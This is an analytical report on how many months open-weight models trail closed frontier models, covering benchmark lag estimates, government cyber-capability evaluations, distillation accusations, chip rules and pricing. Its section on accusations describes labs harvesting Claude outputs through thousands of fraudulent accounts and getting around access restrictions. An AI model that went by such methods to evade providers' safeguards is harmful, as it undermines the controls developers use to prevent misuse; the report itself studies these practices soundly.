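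The team dates each catch-up time by the open model's release. This keeps its latest figures from looking too short, as SemiAnalysis's result for Fable 5 may. Under this rule, one open model can have catch-up times of very different lengths. Kimi K2.5 was the first open model to reach a level that closed models had passed about ten months earlier, so one of its catch-up times is about ten months, although the model itself was less far behind.

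In spring 2026, catch-up times were about 4–6 months on the public benchmarks and 8–10 months on the private ones. SemiAnalysis's 4.8 months for the agentic era is within the public range. But the team found that times on both kinds of benchmark were shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and have been longer since, whereas SemiAnalysis's catch-up time fell between May 2025 and April 2026. The public and private groups share no benchmarks, so a fault in one test is unlikely to explain why times grew in both. The data end before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they can't show whether the summer's open models reversed the trend.

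The catch-up time measured on private benchmarks may be too long. Testers who want to keep their questions secret avoid the Chinese developers' own services and rent the open models from hosting companies that promise not to store any data. Small faults in a host's software can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. The known leaks also favour closed models. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, and testers have sent puzzles from ARC-AGI, a "semi-private" reasoning test, through closed developers' interfaces. If leaks raise closed models' scores, those models reach a given threshold earlier, which lengthens the measured catch-up time. Closed models also tend to be tested more often, which gives them more chances to cross a threshold by luck.

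Few benchmarks test every important model, so the team had to judge whether an untested model would probably have crossed a threshold first, and dropped the data point if so. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these decisions. The researchers overruled some of them, always to include a data point that Opus had rejected.

Private benchmarks also tend to cover different subjects from public ones. The team sorted most of its benchmarks into four subject groups, and the reasoning group, which has the longest catch-up times, consists of three private tests. The extra four months could therefore come from the secrecy or from the subject, though the team leans towards secrecy. It also suspects that the gap is even wider in real work, partly because large closed laboratories have more business customers to learn from, but it calls this speculation.

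### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, avoids the problem with hosting companies by downloading open models and running them on its own cloud servers. It checks the setup by reproducing some of the developers' published scores. CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, which for now is nearly the same as comparing closed with open.

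Like Epoch AI, it uses item response theory to put models on one scale, but in a simpler form and with single tasks in place of whole benchmarks. A model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The formula has no slope term, so a given lead in capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports capability in points, and each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means its odds of success are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 should succeed 76% of the time.

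CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and roughly level with GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The table gives CAISI's scores in per cent.

| Test | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | public | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
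| PortBench (software) | private | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | public | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | semi-private | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
| FrontierScience | public | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | public | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| Three mathematics contests | public | 96–97 | 90–93 | 92–95 | 96–100 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests. It was far behind on three other tests, which account for most of the eight-month gap. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so DeepSeek's poor results on these three are not why it included them.

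DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a public software test, and 34 points behind on PortBench, where the model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. Leaked questions may have raised DeepSeek's score on the public test. But OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same pattern, with 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, and if leaks explain DeepSeek's good result, they may well explain the small OpenAI model's too. PortBench may instead be better at separating the strongest models from the rest. The cybersecurity test supports this explanation, because its tasks are public and DeepSeek V4 Pro was still 39 points behind GPT-5.5.

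The eight months also depend on how CAISI weights the tests. It gives equal weight to five subjects, and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had only one current test each. If only the nine tests in the table counted, the three on which DeepSeek did badly would make up half of the total. With equal weight for every test, they would make up a third, and the lag would probably be shorter. (CAISI's calculation also includes some older benchmarks, so the actual weights may differ.)

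The WeirdML team was reluctant to add CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 results to its own data because CAISI runs the test differently. CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 79% and Opus 4.6 at 63%, while the official scores are about 85% and 69%. The difference matters little within CAISI's own comparison, since it scored DeepSeek the same way, but comparing CAISI's DeepSeek score with the official scores of closed models would exaggerate the lag.

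Another possible objection is that CAISI gives every model the same simple harness and a fixed token budget on the agentic tests. A fixed budget puts a model that needs many tokens at a disadvantage, even if those tokens are cheap. CAISI thinks its choices of harness and budget partly explain why its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'.

CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and rated its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). SemiAnalysis found the same six-month gap between the two models using four agentic tests that CAISI did not use. This agreement is the best outside support for any of SemiAnalysis's catch-up times, but it does not support the headline figure, which is measured from Opus 4.5.

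It is less clear that the lag shrank from eight months to six between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which came out less than two months apart. On the seven software, science and mathematics tests given to both, their scores differ by at most about 2 points. GLM-5.2 scored slightly lower on PortBench, with 41.7% against 43.8%. Its clearest advantage was on the cybersecurity test, with 39% against an estimated 32%. CAISI's July results also leave out ARC-AGI-2, one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest tests. This omission may partly explain the shorter lag.

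Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it was well behind even the older Opus 4.6. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used an answer format that Z.ai recommends. GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it.

### Cyber ability and the time to prepare

The clearest independent evidence that the lag is shrinking comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4–7 months in mid-2026, down from the 6–10 months AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

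AISI uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 separate tasks at four levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience to tasks for specialists with ten or more years in the field. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the second, a model must work through a long series of steps in a simulated company network unaided. The network AISI describes has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

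The American results agree with the shorter figure. By CAISI's count, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber, where CAISI found the model's ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

The middle of AISI's range fell from 8 months to 5.5 in about a year. This is roughly in line with SemiAnalysis's trend, since a lag that halves every 17.5 months would have fallen from 8 months to about 5. But it is weak evidence for a steady halving, because both ranges are wide and the newer one is based on two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI considers its network results weaker than its task results because it has far fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

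The lag in cyber ability also gives defenders, such as banks, hospitals and software companies, time to prepare. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model, but the developer of an open model can do none of this once people have downloaded it. Defenders can use the closed model to find and repair weaknesses before an open model makes the same ability available to everyone without those controls.

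The short end of the range matters most for planning, because one open model is enough to end the preparation time. That time starts only when defenders get access to the closed model, so if a laboratory keeps a strong model to itself at first, defenders gain nothing from the delay unless the laboratory lets them use the model early.

Some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has measured came in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models stayed 4–7 months behind, they would reach that level between August and November. AISI warns against this kind of forecast because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had only matched closed models from before the jump, and later open models might not make the same jump as quickly.

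### Different verdicts on Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was the first major test of whether they could. The British and American institutes jointly examined it in July 2026, before Moonshot had released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts the model clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 and far behind the best American models. On ExploitBench, a public benchmark with 41 tasks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The American models reached the benchmark's highest level on an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

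On AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of ten.

UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone. They also ran the American models without the filters applied to ordinary customers, so the scores compare the models' abilities rather than what the public can get from them.

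The joint assessment doesn't give a lag in months, but the earlier American report implies a rough minimum. In that report, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench, above Kimi K3's 32%. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to developers on 24 April, about three months before the date Moonshot promised for Kimi K3's weights, so the lag was at least that long. The two sets of scores are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other, but that difference is too small to change the conclusion.

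Other tests put Kimi K3 much closer to the frontier. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second, behind Claude Fable 5, on AA-Briefcase, the firm's private test of long office tasks. The model also came first on the firm's version of a test of automating work across business software.

Moonshot's own results were similarly strong. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) reviewed the 35 benchmarks on which Moonshot had published results. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cybersecurity or biology. On FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs and keeps mostly private, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

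The table compares these verdicts. Lags marked with an asterisk are counted up to the launch on 16 July, and the others up to the release of the weights.

| Test | Kimi K3's result | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis composite | above Fable 5 | none, compared with Fable 5 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2–1.6 months* |
| AA-Briefcase (private) | second to Fable 5 | about 1.6 months |
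| Progress Index | level with a closed model from late April | 95 days |
| ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | 32%, against 76% for the best American models | at least 3 months |
| Epoch AI's scale | just below GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.7 months |
| FrontierMath (mostly private) | below GPT-5.2 Pro | more than 7 months* |

Raschka's figure of 95 days is near the middle, but the spread is more informative than any one figure. The subject being tested explains more of the spread than the secrecy of the tasks. Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in programming and office work but well behind in advanced mathematics and cybersecurity. SemiAnalysis's agentic composite has no test devoted to either of the last two. Secrecy does not explain the spread very well, because Kimi K3 did about as well on the private AA-Briefcase as on the mostly public Intelligence Index, and it did badly on ExploitBench, which is public.

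Forecasts differ just as much. scaling01 fitted trend lines to the best American and Chinese scores on two indices. On the Intelligence Index trend lines, Chinese models are 2.9 months behind and would overtake American ones in late 2027. On Epoch AI's scale, they are 6.1 months behind and the lines never cross. scaling01 prefers Epoch AI's scale for judging general ability, because agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. It accepts, though, that the Intelligence Index is a good guide to everyday usefulness.

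### SemiAnalysis's harder test

In November 2026, SemiAnalysis published its own benchmark, GDPx, on which open models do much worse than on the August composite. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law, biology and software engineering. SemiAnalysis wrote the tasks with 14 specialist data companies and chose the fields where it expects the most advanced AI to earn the most money. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes open models as "meaningfully behind" OpenAI and Anthropic.

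The leaderboard from early November, SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, includes these scores:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 12.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 9.6% |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash (open) | DeepSeek | 5.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 3.9% |
| GLM 5.3 (open) | Z.ai | 2.7% |

Contamination is unlikely to explain the ranking, because all these models came out before the benchmark did. Closed models could still have an advantage, because the partners include Datacurve, which sells training data, and a laboratory that buys a lot of such data may have trained on similar tasks.

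The scores of open and closed models overlap. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, a small, cheap open model, beat xAI's closed Grok 4.7 and was not far below Meta's Muse Wonder. Small differences in score mean little. If every task counts equally, the 2.7 points between DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 are five or six tasks out of 206. On the finance and law tasks, nearly every model scored zero.

The gap at the top grew within weeks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in fifth place, was the best model from any other developer, and another Google model was sixth with 10.1%. No open model can therefore have scored higher than 10.1%, just over half the top score. The difference in ability may be larger, because safety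 filters stop some closed models from attempting certain tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which then count as failures.

Open models also did badly on *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work from Surge AI, another data company. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 1.2%, GLM 5.3 scored 0.4% and Kimi K3 scored zero. Some closed models did little better. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 3.2% and its smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.8%.

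GDPx scores don't yet show how many months open models trail closed ones, because the first leaderboard didn't include older closed models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. If those models would also have scored 3–5%, the open models of autumn 2026 were about a year behind on this kind of work. If they would have scored close to zero, the lag was shorter.

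## How open developers catch up

Cloutier and colleagues say that rivals catch up by reverse-engineering and copying each advance, helped by distillation, but they don't measure how much each method contributes. This omission matters for forecasts because closed laboratories and governments can block some methods but not others. Open developers also buy training tasks, and they need computing power to use what they learn. Most of the evidence concerns Chinese companies because they make most of the leading open models.

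### Working out what the leader did

When a developer releases a new kind of model, rivals learn that its method works, even if the details stay secret. Rivals had some warning before o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues mention that OpenAI had published a paper on process rewards, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, and had hired the reasoning researcher Noam Brown. By mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing work on giving models more time to think. OpenAI then confirmed that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, but hid the full chains of thought.

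DeepSeek's paper on R1, from January 2025, shows how a follower filled in the rest. In an experiment called R1-Zero, DeepSeek took the base version of its V3 model and gave it problems with answers that a program could check, mostly in mathematics and code. The model got a reward for a correct answer and for keeping to a set layout. It saw no worked examples of reasoning. For each problem it made a group of attempts, and the training algorithm compared each attempt with the rest of the group:

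advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The algorithm then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely.

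R1-Zero's first-attempt score on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. That was close to the 74% that OpenAI had reported in September 2024 for a version of o1 still in development, though the o1 it released in December scored about 79%. DeepSeek had also tried process rewards and a search method from game-playing programs, but neither worked well. One of the public clues had therefore pointed to a technique that DeepSeek couldn't get to work well, and a simpler one was enough. DeepSeek mainly learned from o1 that reasoning training was worth a serious investment.

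DeepSeek spared other developers most of this work by publishing the method and the weights, although it kept its training data and code private. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thinks Chinese laboratories benefit a great deal from building openly on each other's ideas. He says people in Silicon Valley mostly share technical secrets in private conversations. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, the blogger aiproem relays a stronger claim, that DeepSeek supplies a good base model and everyone else closes the remaining gap with further training. That can't fully explain Kimi K3, which has 75% more parameters than DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

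This route works best when the advance is an idea. If a closed model is better because its developer spent more on data and computing, a rival can understand exactly why and still be unable to copy it.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The teacher's full reasoning is more useful than its answers alone, because the student can imitate every step. A teacher can also write practice problems or grade the student's work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the result depends partly on how many outputs the developer can get from the teacher and how much computing power it has to train the student.

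The R1 paper includes a rare direct comparison of reinforcement learning and distillation, using the same 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Reinforcement learning alone brought the model to 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. Distillation, which trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of R1, brought it to 72.6% with much less computing. Distillation can therefore work far better than reinforcement learning when a small model learns from a much stronger one. The experiment doesn't show how much a large model gains when it is already close to its teacher.

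### The accusations and the replies

The dispute is about distillation without the permission of the teacher model's owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

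Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger numbers. The daily averages below assume that "between May and July" means all 92 days.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
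| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges. Z.ai used most of its traffic to clean up text it had already collected. The counts also miss any material developers buy second-hand. Anthropic says SenseTime got transcripts of other people's Claude sessions from data vendors.

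OpenAI has made similar accusations but published fewer details. According to Just Security, it told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. On 30 September it linked part of another campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that it offered no hard evidence.

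The American government went further on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies claimed that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One, 2026). CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

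In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. The allegation bears directly on the SemiAnalysis study because Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on the study's composite. But Fable 5 came out on 9 June and K3 on 16 July, so Fable's outputs could have gone into only the last five weeks of work on K3. Anthropic's September account doesn't clearly support Kratsios either. In the ten days of Moonshot traffic it describes most closely, the vast majority of requests went to Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and that some credited K3's technical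 innovations.

The accused companies have said little. None of the three accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. DeepSeek did address an older accusation when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, saying that it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on OpenAI outputs, though web pages in the training data contained some.

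China's Ministry of Commerce called the September allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation to learn from each other's models. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The response leaves unclear whether the ministry disputes the facts or only the word "attack".

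Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures. The company also competes with the firms it accuses and has long supported restrictions on chip sales to China. But two companies and several agencies describe much the same practice, so the accusations are probably not all invented.

### How much distillation helps

The size of the campaigns doesn't show how much they achieved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. Anthropic says its own research found a "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no scores. The claim is plausible, given DeepSeek's results with 800,000 examples.

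Volume is a poor guide to quality, though. Alibaba had more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, yet Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026, put Moonshot and Z.ai at the open frontier, with Alibaba and DeepSeek a step behind. (Some of Alibaba's harvest may have come too late for the models they were judging.)

Lambert mainly argues that distillation helps with a shrinking part of the work. A developer can use a teacher model's transcripts to train a model's initial behavior as an agent, but most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, where the model has to make its own attempts. The final training run of a large model may involve 20 to 40 million attempts. Lambert thinks having Fable or GPT-5.6 grade them all would be extremely expensive and slow, and might work no better than a grader built for the job.

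Lambert and Brand add that the strongest model is not reliably the best teacher. One of the best open datasets for teaching reasoning still uses answers from QwQ-32B, an old model, and researchers who tried stronger teachers have not found a dependable way to improve on it. Lambert and Brand also argue that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with K3 by training on its outputs. This argument is weaker than it seems, because few companies have a base model of K3's size or the computing power to train one. Beren (2026) similarly concludes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that data from frontier models gives reasoning training a very good start but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

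The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable. A model that has first learned from a teacher can solve more of the practice problems, so it has more successes to learn from. This could matter because, under the formula in the R1 paper, if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If distillation raises its success rate to 10%, that chance rises to 81%.

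Anthropic's counts also weaken Lambert's point about cost. Alibaba alone made well over 100 million requests through fraudulent accounts in three months, and Anthropic says both DeepSeek and Z.ai used Claude to grade answers. A slow outside grader would still delay a large training run, so Lambert is probably right that followers do most of this stage themselves.

Both sides accept that distillation gives a head start, but they disagree about its size. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), also by Lambert, calls distillation "not a panacea" and predicts that new rules against it won't decide the balance between open and closed models. But in the podcast, Lambert estimates that samples from a leading model can save a follower "a few months" in a specific domain. Adding three months to SemiAnalysis's latest catch-up time would raise it from 4.8 months to 7.8, only slightly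 shorter than the 8.5 of the reasoning era. Distillation could therefore explain most of the latest fall in the catch-up time even if it matters little for whether open developers stay competitive. Nobody has published an experiment that tests this by training a near-frontier model with and without a closed teacher.

Kimi K3's poor results in cybersecurity are a possible sign that it was distilled from Claude. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may be strong where Claude answers freely and weak where Anthropic's filters block the answer. The same pattern would fit a company that trained more on programming and office work. Anthropic has also found that distilled models can gain dangerous abilities from exchanges that barely touch on dangerous subjects, which counts somewhat against the distillation explanation.

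### Buying training tasks

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that are hard enough to teach the model something and that a program can score without rewarding false solutions. Specialist companies build and sell these tasks as "environments". Lambert compares this trade to chip manufacturing, where the first customers pay for the expensive new technology. The leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and the followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount.

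The discount makes commercial sense. Experts take a long time to build an environment for, say, accounting, but selling another copy costs almost nothing. Once the leading developers' models have mastered it, those developers need harder tasks, and the seller can earn extra money from developers who are still behind. An old environment may be about as useful to them as a new one, because their models still fail at the tasks. Unlike distillation, this trade breaks no one's terms of service, unless the first buyer paid for exclusive use.

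There is little evidence that Chinese laboratories buy much outside data. When Lambert and Brand visited some of them in April 2026, they were surprised by how little the researchers seemed to use, although Brand wasn't sure how far to trust what they were told. By July they were hearing of new data companies in China and of laboratories that wanted to buy data. No one has published prices or volumes. The trade may be growing quickly, but it seems unlikely to explain much of the catching up before the summer of 2026.

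Followers can also build environments themselves. This is easiest in programming, because public code repositories contain many real problems and tests to check the solutions. That may be why open models are closest to the frontier in programming. Lambert expects them to have more trouble in law, healthcare and accounting, where the data is private and scoring an answer takes an expert. A leading laboratory could pay for exclusive rights in those fields to extend its lead.

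### Why more computing power did not widen the gap

Closed laboratories rarely disclose what they spend on training a model, so exact comparisons are rare. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. DeepSeek put the final training run of V3, which roughly matched GPT-4o, at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. A standard estimate of training computation multiplies the number of parameters a model uses per token by the number of training tokens and by six. By this estimate, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and DeepSeek V3 about 3.3 × 10²⁴. V3 came out five months later, used less than a tenth of the computation and scored 8 points higher on SemiAnalysis's composite.

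According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Lambert expected such spending advantages to widen the gap between open and closed models and was surprised when they didn't, especially from the second half of 2025 on.

Lambert offers one possible reason, that performance rises with the logarithm of computing power. Each tenfold increase then adds about the same number of points, so a laboratory that always has ten times as much as its rival keeps a constant lead in points, however large both budgets become. The lead in time is

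lead in years = log(ratio of computing power) / log(yearly growth factor),

where the growth factor includes better methods as well as more chips. With a tenfold advantage and tenfold growth a year, the leader is one year ahead. If growth speeds up to a hundredfold a year, the same advantage is worth only six months. This would explain how open developers could get closer in months without closing the difference in resources, and it fits the finding that the lag has stayed roughly constant when counted in closed releases. The growth rates here are invented, and the formula ignores everything a follower learns from the leader.

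Total spending also exaggerates the difference in what developers spend on training. OpenAI needs a large share of its chips to serve about a billion people, and Anthropic serves a great many companies. Lambert and Brand point out that Chinese developers have far fewer customers, so they can use more of their chips for research. They also pay less for staff, and Brand describes teams of two or three hundred people in their mid-twenties who all want to make one model good. Developers who are behind also don't have to pay for the leader's failed experiments, and a Moonshot engineer told Lambert that catching up costs less than advancing the frontier.

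Chinese developers probably also have more chips than they used to. Lambert and Brand think access to restricted chips grew substantially in late 2025 and early 2026, through smuggling and through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire repeats American officials' claim that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips. DeepSeek has also adapted V4 to run on Huawei's chips, and the Chinese company behind the LongCat models says it trained its latest one entirely on domestic chips. But chips are still in short supply. When V4 came out, DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to serve the Pro version to most customers.

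### The new chip rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese laboratory could rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing any. That month, the United States tried to close this route by introducing a licensing rule for remote access to advanced AI chips.

A developer that loses its rented chips may have to release models less often. That would lengthen its average lag even if each new model were no further behind at release than before. For example, if a developer releases a model every six months and each one is three months behind at release, the lag grows from three months to nine before the next release and averages six. With a year between releases, the lag grows to fifteen months and averages nine.

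Other open developers would normally fill some of those gaps, but those that also rent chips abroad face the same rule. McGuire argues that closing every loophole, including access to chipmaking tools and to American models, could stretch the American lead to years. The counterargument is that Chinese chips are improving and that scarcity has already pushed developers to use less computing. In early December the rule was still too new to have affected any released model, and its effect will depend on how many licences the government grants.

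### What else could lengthen the lag

Closed laboratories also have an advantage in data from real users. When people use Claude Code or Codex at work, they constantly give the models new problems and show by their reactions whether the solutions were good. In a mid-2026 forecast, Lambert calls this the first clear technical area in which closed laboratories could dominate, possibly by training on user feedback as it comes in. Open developers can't reconstruct those problems from public benchmarks, but they can get some of them in other ways. The resold Claude transcripts that Anthropic describes are records of real work, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one of its models partly to collect developers' sessions. Open developers with popular programming services also gather their own data.

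AI-assisted research could matter more. McGuire suggests that the American lead may already be growing because the laboratories use AI to build their next models. A closed laboratory can use its strongest model for research months before anyone outside sees it. If it never releases the model, rivals can't distill it, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill its restricted Mythos models. Brand expects the most advanced abilities to become less accessible in this way, while those just below them become cheap and common.

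But followers benefit from AI research assistants too. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to work on model architecture and training environments, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. As long as laboratories sell models nearly as strong as the ones they use themselves, much of the acceleration spreads to their rivals. The lag would grow mainly if the gap between internal and public models grew, which the laboratories largely control.

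Funding is the most immediate weakness of open developers. Lambert predicted that Chinese developers would be the first to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of 2026, and that their models would show the effect three to nine months later. If so, a slowdown would show up only in 2027, and the strong open models of autumn 2026 are not evidence against the prediction. But Chinese developers have lower costs, and some have backing that doesn't depend on model sales. Alibaba, for example, can use open models to attract developers to its cloud business.

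A developer under financial pressure could also keep training strong models but stop releasing them openly. Brand notes that MiniMax's licences have become steadily more restrictive. In July 2026, the pressure to stay open seemed stronger. President Xi Jinping publicly committed China to openness in AI, and Alibaba said its next large Qwen model would be open, a change from its earlier practice. If companies like these stopped releasing their models openly, open models would fall behind even if the companies kept making progress at the same rate as closed developers.

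## What use, prices and revenue show

Customers judge a model on their own work, which no benchmark copies exactly. If open models did that work as well as closed ones for less money, customers should shift their spending to them. During 2026 customers moved much of their use to open models, but only a little of their spending.

### The commodity argument

Some fear that open models will erode closed laboratories' margins. Any company with the right chips can sell access to an open model, so hosts compete and the price falls towards the cost of running it. If the model is good enough for some job, customers would switch or threaten to, and the closed laboratory would have to cut its own price to a similar level. That price would cover the chips used to answer customers' requests, but not the research and training behind the next model.

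According to *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, models are already interchangeable for the vast majority of requests, and customers buy on price. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15* of the newsletter *Patience on AI*, argues that open models can set the price without winning much of the market. A customer who could plausibly switch to an open model can ask their current provider for a discount and stay. A small market share for open models therefore doesn't disprove the claim that models are interchangeable and customers buy on price.

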